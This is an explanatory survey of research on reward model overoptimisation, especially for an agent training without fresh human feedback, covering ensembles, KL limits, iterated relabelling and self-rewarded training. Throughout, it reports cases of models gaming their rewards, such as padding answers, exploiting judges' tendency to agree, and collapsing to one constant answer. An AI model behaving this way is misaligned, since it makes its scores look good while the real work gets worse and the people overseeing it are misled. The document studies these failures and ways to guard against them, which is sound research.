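With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Above that, more labels led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Quadrupling the number of labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times brought no gain. An agent that no longer receives human feedback therefore probably can't make up for missing labels by training its reward model for longer on the old ones.

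The language model being optimised peaked at almost the same KL divergence whether it had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, though the larger model gained less because it started from a higher score. The comparison covers only these two sizes, and both models belong to the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may break down for systems that can actively manipulate their reward model.

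Earlier work found no clean formula for the effect of label count. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed.

In this argument, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* answers, and because the draws are independent, the labels carry no information about any others. At most, the labels let a policy pick the best answer it has information about, and the best of *N* draws is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Separately, a policy whose KL divergence from its starting point is at most *K* nats can gain no more than σ√(2K). The lower of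 the two bounds applies, so extra KL divergence stops being useful at about log(pM) nats, where *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-log curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score with error-free labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm did about as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this particular curve. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

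The study trained no policies. It used best-of-n and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, and all the preferences came from the gold model. It is also unclear whether either set of curves holds for generative reward models, which write their judgements as text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL divergence for policies and reward models of several sizes, but it fits no law to them and notes that how the KL values were originally processed has not been fully reconstructed.

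### What an agent can measure on its own

An agent that no longer receives human feedback cannot find the peak in the gold score from its predicted score alone. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to *d* while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell, so the agent would record a rising score on either side of the peak. Calculating where the peak lies requires *a* and *b*, which come from fitting the curve to true rewards, the human judgements the agent no longer gets.

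The agent can measure how far it has moved from its starting policy, as KL divergence, because this requires only the current policy and a copy of the starting one. However, it has no way to determine how far is too far. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to training time. If that holds, an agent that trains through a gap twice as long moves twice as far along the curve.

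### A limit on KL divergence

People can choose a stopping point while they are still in contact with the agent. They could optimise a test copy of the policy, judge its answers at intervals, note the divergence at which quality peaks, and program the agent to stop there. The usual alternative is a KL penalty, which reduces the reward by a multiple of the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty affected the gold score as early stopping does. It made training settle at a lower divergence but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

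If the estimate of the peak may be wrong, it is safer to stop too early than too late, because stopping early forfeits at most the gain at the peak, while the formula sets no limit on the loss from going past it. Suppose people estimate that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula, and set the limit at the estimated peak, *d* = 5. If *b* is really 0.2, the peak is at 2.5, and by *d* = 5 the gain has fallen to zero. A limit of 2.5 would have given them the full gain in that case, and three quarters of it if their original estimate was right.

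Under the rule Aouad and colleagues propose, the limit can rise by about 2.3 nats when the number of labels grows tenfold. But their formula doesn't give the starting value, because nobody knows *p* for a real reward model, so people would still have to locate the peak at least once. The limit also has to be measured with the optimisation method the agent will use, since a limit suited to reinforcement learning would be far too loose for best-of-n.

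### Ensembles with a conservative score

A limit does not correct the reward model's errors, but an ensemble may remove some of them. In McKinney and colleagues' grid world, averaging five reward models removed spurious high scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles on language models, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five reward models fitted to the same labels from different random starting points. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran versions in which 25% of the labels were wrong.

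They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are conservative because disagreement among the five lowers the combined score. The scores below are made up, and the multiple is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
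| Overrated by one model | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

A policy that maximises the mean prefers the overrated answer. Under either conservative score it prefers the sound one.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation with either conservative score. Averaging the models' scores did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative scores reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Ensembles of four and five models worked about equally well, and ensembles of three did worse.

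These results apply unusually well to an agent out of contact, because the reward models never received new labels. But most of the reinforcement learning runs lasted only 3,000 steps, and an agent on its own for months could take many more.

Disagreement within the ensemble could also be a warning sign, which an agent can track without human help and could use to stop learning when it passes a preset level. When Coste and colleagues trained policies on the mean score, the variance between the five models rose to 2.5 to 3 times its starting level. With noisy labels and the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%.

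### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

If all five models score a bad answer at 4.8, the mean and the lowest score are both 4.8 and the variance is zero, so the conservative scores do not penalise the answer and the alarm does not go off.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models often share errors. They used mostly human preference data and compared two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. In one, the models started from the same pretrained language model (one already trained on a large body of text) and differed only in the random seed used to fit them to preferences. In the other, the researchers also pretrained each model separately. All the models were about equally accurate on held-out labels, but they gave different scores to the answers that optimisation produced, especially when they had been pretrained separately.

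Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In one summarisation test with best-of-n, the summaries chosen by a separately pretrained ensemble beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. Separate pretraining is much more expensive, so most projects would probably have to use ensembles with shared pretraining.

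Even the better ensembles left some failures untouched:

- A policy trained to be a helpful assistant wrote about half its answers as lists. In the preference data, about 8% of answers were lists, with no difference between preferred and rejected ones.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary has less in it to get wrong.

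Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well for answers near the borderline between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate the same way. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards these distant answers.

They judged the policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a general language model that had not been trained on those data. The language model revealed more reward hacking. An automatic checker trained on the same labels as the reward model can share its mistakes, so it is a poor substitute for the people who no longer give feedback.

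Coste and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion than Eisenstein and colleagues, but the two studies are compatible. Coste and colleagues generated their labels with a gold model and, in the noisy runs, flipped a quarter of them at random. Random label errors affect separately trained models differently, and an ensemble is good at cancelling those differences. Human preferences, however, contain patterns that every model learns and optimisation then exaggerates, such as a slight liking for longer summaries. The findings of Eisenstein and colleagues are therefore probably the better guide for an agent that learned from people.

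### When a small KL divergence hides a large error

A KL limit relies on the idea that a policy close to its starting point can't collect much undeserved reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Huge errors are still rare in this case, but much more common than under a bell curve.

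Suppose the starting policy's chance of giving an answer that the reward model overrates by more than *t* points is 1/t³, so that one answer in a million is overrated by more than 100 points. A new policy gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average predicted reward is at least 1 point higher, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08 nats. If it instead gives answers overrated by more than 10,000 points once in 10,000 answers, the average predicted reward still rises by at least 1, with a divergence of only about 0.002 nats. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 1 would require a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats.

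In the heavy-tailed case, some policy can achieve arbitrarily high predicted reward within any KL limit. Its true reward hardly changes, because nearly all its answers are the same as before. This would look ideal to an agent monitoring itself, because its score would rise sharply while its KL divergence stayed close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues then checked two openly available reward models for heavy tails. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that this model would score extremely highly. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward for 13 nats of KL divergence, which is a very poor trade. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out text that would allow a much better trade. Even if a policy that exploits such text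 exists, training might not find it.

Light-tailed errors in a reward model are not enough to make optimising against it safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are also independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, but Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers and scores all others correctly. If these errors vary more widely than true quality does, almost all of the highest predicted scores go to mediocre answers that the model overrates. Selecting for ever higher scores then returns true quality to the average, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at each level of quality.

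People can guard against the heavy-tailed case in advance by capping the reward, so that no single answer can earn an extremely high one. The cap is a drawback where real outcomes are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive under a bounded reward to account for very large gains or losses.

### Choosing among samples with fixed weights

An agent that stops learning when human feedback ends can still overoptimise the reward model if it keeps using best-of-n sampling, because the gold score can fall as n rises.

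*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where true reward begins to fall the hacking threshold. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward of best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. If people test increasing values of n before human feedback stops and see true reward rise and then fall, it won't rise again at a larger n. If true reward is still rising at the largest n they tested, it could start to fall just beyond that value.

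Optimising against some reward models never lowers the true quality of the answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount, so it still ranks them perfectly. A decline depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

Best-of-n has a built-in safeguard for single answers, because n fixes the KL divergence from the model's original behaviour. With 64 samples, the divergence is about 3.2 nats, and it does not grow with time out of contact. The safeguard is weaker for an agent that acts in sequence, because the divergences at each step add up. An agent that picks the best of 64 options ten times in a row may be about 32 nats from its original behaviour. A value of n that people tested on single answers may therefore be too high for long tasks.

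An optimiser can also change a model's prompt while the weights stay fixed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case reported by Wahi (2026) in which an automatic change to a prompt raised a measure called rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started to mimic the expected wording, and its precision in identifying defects did not improve. An agent that rewrites its own instructions to raise a score could fail in the same way without any training.

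*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard answers a learned safety model rejects and then choose the remaining answer with the highest reward. If the safety model wrongly accepts some unsafe answers and the reward model scores those highly, choosing by reward makes an unsafe answer more likely than choosing at random. Suppose 1% of accepted answers are unsafe and the reward model ranks them above all others. A system that picks at random among accepted answers gives an unsafe one 1% of the time, while a system that picks the highest-reward answer out of 100 accepted ones does so 63% of the time.

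## What repeated human relabelling achieves

Gao and colleagues added no new labels while the policy trained in their language-model experiments, so those experiments can't show what repeated human relabelling would have contributed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the same kind of experiment with labels refreshed, using small language models. It repeats the whole process of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in rounds.

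### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues also used a gold reward model in place of people, with 7 billion parameters. The policy was a 410-million-parameter language model already trained on example answers, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. They then trained a new proxy and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps, with a KL penalty weight of 0.0001, which was so low that the penalty did little to constrain the policy. They ran four rounds and repeated almost every setup with eight random seeds.

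The first round amounts to ordinary training on a frozen reward model. In that round, the gold score dropped steeply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and went below zero. In the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original language model each round still had positive gold scores at that KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method.

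Relabelling mainly repairs the reward model for the kinds of answer it covers. Wolf and colleagues compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores as training went on. In every round, the two drifted apart again at high KL divergence, once the policy had moved past the answers in the labelled data. If human feedback stopped after four rounds, the agent would probably still overoptimise eventually, but it could train for longer first.

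More rounds of relabelling might not produce a stable reward model. Wolf and colleagues, borrowing a definition from earlier theory, call a reward model stable if retraining it on the behaviour it produces gives the same reward model again. Repeated retraining provably converges to a stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model changes behaviour only slightly. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition, because a small change in scores can make a quite different policy the best one.

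### What to keep from earlier rounds

Each new reward model was trained on one of three sets of labels: the newest 1,000, a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, or every label so far. Using every label worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The sample did slightly better than the newest labels alone.

Keeping all the labels helps partly because the fourth reward model then has 4,000 of them instead of 1,000. But quantity can't explain all the benefit of refreshing the labels. Reward models that used only the newest labels had no more of them in the fourth round than in the first, and the policies trained on those models still did much better. The newer labels covered answers from a policy that had already been optimised, where the first reward model had been weakest.

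In the HalfCheetah experiment, a reward model fitted mostly to competent running trained new agents badly. Wolf and colleagues also restarted the policy each round and scored it with a model fitted to a later policy's answers, but they avoided this problem, probably because their restarted policy could already write passable answers and so had no equivalent of the flailing stage.

Combining old reward models was less useful than keeping old labels. With the smaller proxies, averaging either the scores or the parameters of all the reward models so far did not clearly beat using the newest one. With the larger proxies, using the average score and using the lowest score both gave results by the fourth round that were close to those from keeping every label.

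Some of the benefit may be available without new human labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) repeatedly reweight the old comparisons to suit the current policy and report significantly better results than standard RLHF.

### Policies that did not recover

The remaining choice was whether to start the policy each round from the original language model, from the policy the last round produced, or from a blend of the last round's starting and final parameters.

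Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued training from the previous round overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model did not fix this. With the same scheme for choosing labels, policies that restarted from the original improved every round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that prolonged optimisation had left little variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy produces. Suppose an overoptimised policy writes a sensible answer once in a million attempts. A training run that samples 200,000 answers then has about an 82% chance of including no sensible ones, in which case even a perfect reward model would have none to reward.

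Blended starting points did better and improved steadily on average. However, they did not recover the runs that had overoptimised badly, and they never quite matched the restarts.

New labels may not be enough to repair an agent that has overoptimised during a gap in contact. If the agent carries a copy of its policy from before the gap, people can train that copy on a refreshed reward model instead. They lose anything useful the agent learned in the meantime, a drawback Wolf and colleagues also see in restarting.

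These were small models, and their labeller was a network that applied the same standard in every round. Human labellers are less consistent, and the people using a product change what they ask of it.

### Monthly refresh in a product

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes refresh on a much larger scale. Meta trained 70-billion-parameter language models to be engaging as chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators supplied the comparisons for the reward model. The team released fifteen versions between 11 March 2024 and 25 March 2025, at intervals of 12 to 41 days, with an average of 27.

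They also retrained the reward model about every four to six weeks in late 2024, adding new labels to the old ones each time. They tested each reward model on labels from before and after its training, which gives an unusually direct measure of how quickly a frozen model goes out of date. For each batch of labels, the table compares how often the 23 September model predicted annotators' choices with how often a model trained on that batch did. In recorded chats, annotators judged the last reply of an existing conversation, while in live chats they talked to the character themselves.

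| Batch of labels | Recorded chats: September model | Recorded chats: renewed model | Live chats: September model | Live chats: renewed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 72.5% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 18 October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| 18 November | 55.8% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 62.8% |
| 29 December | 57.5% | 74.2% | 51.3% | 66.9% |

Within 25 days, the September model predicted preferences in live chats no better than chance (50%). Its accuracy didn't fall noticeably after that, so by this measure a one-month gap was about as harmful as a three-month gap.

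Not all of the fall comes from the policy, because the conversations and the product changed between batches as well as the chat model. These figures can't separate the causes. But the renewed models lost at most one percentage point on the September batch, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that old labels are worth keeping.

A separate trial isolated the effect of fresh prompts. The team trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the fresh conversations had 10.6% more engagement per active user.

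### Predicted and actual improvement

Before the public launch in July 2024, annotators compared each version from the second to the seventh with its predecessor. They preferred the newer one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, with an average of 51.3%. The reward model's preference for the newer version ranged from 53.6% to 57.6% and averaged 56.3%. Since 50% means no improvement, the reward model predicted nearly five times the improvement that annotators saw, even with repeated human relabelling. An agent that no longer received human feedback would have only the reward model's estimate.

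After the launch, trials with real users replaced these comparisons. For seven days, randomly chosen users got either the new version or the current one. Most new versions increased engagement, but version 12, of 25 November 2024, did not. How widely people used the characters barely changed (up 0.05%), and active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised these measures by 4.5% and 18.2% respectively.

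The reward model scored version 12 above version 11 in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users, the best result of any release. Version 12 won only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had moved the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning, and they cap the win rate itself at 65%, with a target of 60%.

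The difference between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign than the limit. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded the limit, at 66.5% and 68.1%, but were among the most successful releases. (Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but their results table gives 68.1% for version 14.) The win rates differed by 27 points for version 12 and by no more than 11 points for any other version after the launch. But this evidence comes from a single failure, so nobody knows how large a difference is too large.

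A second reward model, which compared the two replies side by side instead of scoring each alone, did not help. It rated version 12 higher in 66.8% of comparisons. Both reward models were trained on the same preference data and seem to have shared the error, much as the models in an ensemble do.

An agent out of contact could have detected part of this. It could have found the 27-point difference between the two win rates, because calculating them takes a reward model, a copy of the previous version and two stored sets of prompts. It could not have detected the fall in engagement, because measuring that takes users. Without the engagement data, the agent would have had one very good score and one poor one, and no way to tell which to believe. People can set an alarm for such a difference before contact ends, but they need to have seen a failure first to set it sensibly.

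### What refresh does not correct

Some drift has causes other than the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chat model was imitating earlier turns of the conversation, and the remedy was to clean up the prompts.

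Users' casual feedback was also a poor substitute for annotators' labels. People often press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them or saying good night, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learns to favour flattery. The team used such models only to help select training examples, not as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Repeated relabelling also keeps an agent close only to what the labels measure. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes a plausible failure in which users favour a trait such as sycophancy or emotional warmth, and each round of training on their latest preferences can push the model further towards it. Users might start to object once the trait became extreme, but until then new labels would reinforce the drift.

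### An objective that leaves something out

Engagement is only one of the things people might want from a chat service. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general problem mathematically. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A robot indefinitely optimises a proxy, which is an objective that includes only some of the attributes.

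The paper's first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could get a better score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

In an imaginary example, a robot runs a greenhouse for owners who value food, *x*, and soil condition, *y*, which can be negative. The true value is 10*x* + *y*. Each extra unit of food wears out the soil more than the last, so the robot can reach only states in which *x*² + *y* is at most 100. The proxy counts only food.

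| Food | Best possible soil | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 109 |
| 5 | 75 | 125 |
| 9 | 19 | 109 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 15 | −125 | 25 |
| 20 | −300 | −100 |

Starting from one unit of food, the robot at first makes its owners better off. The value to them peaks at five units and returns to its starting level at nine. Beyond nine units, the owners would have been better off without the robot, although its own score has risen at every step. The curve has the same shape as the ones Gao and colleagues measured, but it does not depend on random error, because the proxy is perfectly accurate about food.

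A second theorem gives the exact condition under which such losses have no limit. For every level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which here means that it includes its edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. In the greenhouse, every state worth at least 100 has between 0 and 10 units of food and soil between 0 and 100, so the condition holds at that level, as it does at every other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value below any given level, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough.

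The condition can fail, because the danger comes from trade-offs that get steadily worse. If each unit of food instead took a constant 5 points from the soil, the owners would gain 10 points and lose 5 every time, and a robot that cared only about food would serve them well forever.

Neth raises two objections to this account in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The first concerns the proviso about falling far enough. If the greenhouse soil could never fall below 50, the robot would have to stop at about 7.1 units of food, where the true value is 120.7, and the owners would still be better off than at the start. The second is that the compactness condition excludes any scale of value with a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimising a proxy can do harm on such a scale too. Both objections seem right, but they weaken the claim of unlimited loss more than the claim that value rises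 and then falls.

Neth also points out that the result is about the long run and doesn't establish how soon the harm arrives, which matters for an agent facing a two-week blackout. When *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was reviewed for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one concern among the reviewers was how far its results apply to current real-world settings, according to the meta-review. The results fit learned reward models only loosely, because these models rarely leave out an attribute altogether, though one whose training labels never involved soil might come close to leaving soil out.

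### How far an agent may go between checks

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who updates the proxy at regular intervals, based on how resources are currently distributed. They show that, at least in theory, this produces value for the person even if the agent behaves adversarially wherever the proxy doesn't constrain it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls such schemes dynamic incentive protocols and names a second remedy, impact minimisation, which limits how much the agent changes the world. A reviewer's summary of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) connects the two remedies. It describes an agent that moves slowly enough for interaction with the person to work, and a combination of interaction and low impact.

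In the greenhouse example, the owners can lose more when the robot changes food output faster. Along the row of best possible states, the true value equals 125 − (*x* − 5)². Suppose the owners check at intervals and tell the robot to grow more food if *x* is below 5 and to restore the soil if *x* is above 5. If food output can change by at most *D* units between checks, the robot overshoots the peak by at most *D*, and the owners lose at most *D*² compared with the best state. This loss is at most 1 point when *D* = 1, but it can be 100 when *D* = 10.

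If the owners' instructions are always one interval out of date, the robot can overshoot by 2*D*, and the largest loss is four times as high as it would be without the delay. To get back to the original limit, the robot would have to move half as far between checks.

The arrangement works in the greenhouse on four conditions:

- The owners can tell, from the current state, whether more food or better soil is worth more to them.
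- They are able to put soil into the proxy once they see it declining.
- The robot moves only a limited distance between checks.
- The damage is reversible, so that an instruction to restore the soil can succeed.

The robot can safely move only a limited distance between checks, however long the gap. A slow robot could safely go months without a check, while a fast one might need several a day. An agent out of contact therefore has a total safe allowance for the whole gap. If the robot is at the peak when contact ends and its owners can accept a loss of 4 points, it may increase food output by up to 2 units while they are away, whether that is a week or a year.

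The allowance also has to cover things that the proxy leaves out. The calculation above assumes that the robot never damages the soil without growing more food in return. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not guarantee this, because it only requires the robot to raise its proxy. The robot could produce 5.1 units of food and leave the soil at −300. A limit on food output would not prevent that, but a limit on total change to the greenhouse would, if that total included the soil.

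A limit on KL divergence restricts how much the policy changes. It can't replace a limit on changes to the surroundings, because even a fixed policy can alter them a great deal. A robot that plants the same crop in the same way every day has a KL divergence of zero, but the soil gets a little worse each time. Its owners may need both limits. The limit on changes to the surroundings is more important where damage is permanent, because the owners can undo a change to the policy by restoring an old copy.

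## Language models that train on their own judgement

Some language models train without human relabelling, using rewards from another model or from themselves. These rewards can change along with the policy, which might keep them useful for behaviour that no person has labelled, but their errors can change too.

Mathematics is a good subject for testing models that train on their own judgement, because researchers can hide the correct answers during training and use them afterwards to check the results.

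### Rewarding agreement with the majority

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A program extracted the final answers and found the most common one for each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers call this method self-rewarded training.

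Training a model on its own majority answers can work because a majority is often more accurate than a single attempt. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five attempts is then right 68% of the time. Training on the majority answer makes the right answer more common, so the next majority is more reliable. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and training makes the model worse.

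The researchers used three training sets and measured accuracy on separate competition problems. With each set, peak accuracy was about double the starting model's. With two of them, self-rewarded training roughly matched the peak accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning with the correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. On it, the self-rewarded model reached about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. After 1,200 steps, the self-rewarded model answered 1 to every problem, along with a few unrelated words. A 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on DAPO, and the smaller model collapsed on one of the easier sets when it went through the problems more than twice.

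### How agreement rises while accuracy falls

Take a made-up problem whose correct answer is 45, with five sampled answers at each stage instead of 32.

| Stage | Sampled answers | Majority answer | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 45, 1, 30, 1, 18 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Middle | 1, 45, 1, 30, 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Late | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0% |

The learning algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other four. In the early stage, an answer of 1 earns a reward of 1 while the other four average 0.25, so the difference is +0.75 and the update makes that answer more likely. The correct answer, 45, earns 0 while the other four average 0.5. Its difference is −0.5, the same as for 30 and 18, so training discourages all three equally.

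By the middle stage, the model gives the answer 1 more often, so 1 wins the vote again, by a wider margin. When all five answers agree, every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing more from this problem and cannot recover the correct answer.

This explains how the model could settle on a wrong answer to one problem, but not why it gave the same answer to all of them. Part of the reason is that one network handles every problem, so an update that makes the answer 1 more likely on one problem can make it more likely on others. A policy that gives the same answer to everything also earns the highest possible reward, as Shafayat and colleagues point out, because its answers always agree.

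When problems are hard, training is more likely to produce a model that ignores the problem and always gives the same answer. If the model's answers to a problem already agree 90% of the time, switching to a constant answer raises the reward by only 0.1. If they agree 40% of the time, switching raises it by 0.6, and learning to solve the problem may be much harder than ignoring it.

The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped at about the point where accuracy collapsed. In Gao and colleagues' runs on frozen reward models, by contrast, the predicted score rose smoothly past the peak. An agent cut off from human feedback could watch for such a jump without having any correct answers. But the jump came with the collapse rather than before it, so the agent would also need to restore an earlier copy of its policy.

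### Stored answers and easier problems

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. One was to stop training early, using correct answers for 1% of DAPO (about 174 problems) to decide when. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small labelled set was enough to find a good stopping point. People could give an agent such a set before contact ends.

The researchers also replaced the changing majority vote with a fixed one. They recorded the starting model's majority answer to each problem once, before training, and trained on those stored answers. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the original method's. A policy that answers 1 to every problem no longer earns full reward, because it gets credit only where the stored answer is 1.

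Wolf and colleagues found that new human labels on the policy's latest answers reduced overoptimisation, whereas updating the majority-vote labels here brought little benefit and made training unstable. The results probably differ because only the human labels add information from outside the policy.

The third method was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The researchers chose these either by how often the starting model was right or by how often its answers agreed with each other. The second way doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Accuracy didn't collapse in three passes through the data, and it became comparable to accuracy after training on the whole set with correct answers. The average reward quickly rose to about 0.9, so the model had little to gain from giving the same answer to every problem. It also had little left to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues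 accept that accuracy could still collapse with more training.

An agent could pick easy problems for itself by measuring agreement. But this rule would exclude unfamiliar tasks, which may come up during a long period without human feedback.

### Asking a model whether the answer is correct

Majority voting works only where answers are short enough to match against each other. A more general method is to have a language model judge the answers, since it can judge almost any text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) prompted a model with "Is the answer correct?" for each solution. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "Yes".

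In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model judged its own solutions to grade-school word problems. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when it was trained using the correct answers. But when the researchers continued training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising.

The late solutions contained less and less mathematics. They repeated the final answer many times or called it the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these phrases exploited acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

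Freezing the judge is not a reliable fix. Early in training, a frozen copy of the model worked about as well as one that changed with the policy. With two other frozen models as judges, accuracy peaked and then declined. A frozen judge still evaluates whatever the policy writes, so the policy can learn to write what the judge accepts. Stored majority votes, which were successful, avoid this problem because each vote is a fixed answer that the wording of a solution cannot change.

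The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four judges: the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. One low score reduces this average considerably. If three judges give "Yes" a 99% chance and the fourth gives it 1%, the combined score is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found kinds of argument that most of the judges scored highly.

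The result is discouraging for ensembles of language-model judges. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an ensemble of reward models was more robust when its members were pretrained separately. These judges came from different developers, but they all overrated confident claims, perhaps because they had trained on similar text.

### A small share of known answers

Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by including the correct answer in the judge's instructions for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run with known answers for 10% of problems, and declined slightly with 1%.

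They explain that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The size of the differences between rewards may also matter, because training compares six solutions to each problem by the raw difference between their rewards. As a made-up example, suppose the judge gives a trick solution a 99% chance of being correct and an honest solution 90%. The two rewards differ by about 0.1. When the judge is given the correct answer, it might give 99% to a correct solution and 0.1% to an incorrect trick, a difference of 6.9. One problem with a known answer would then count for about as much as 70 problems without one.

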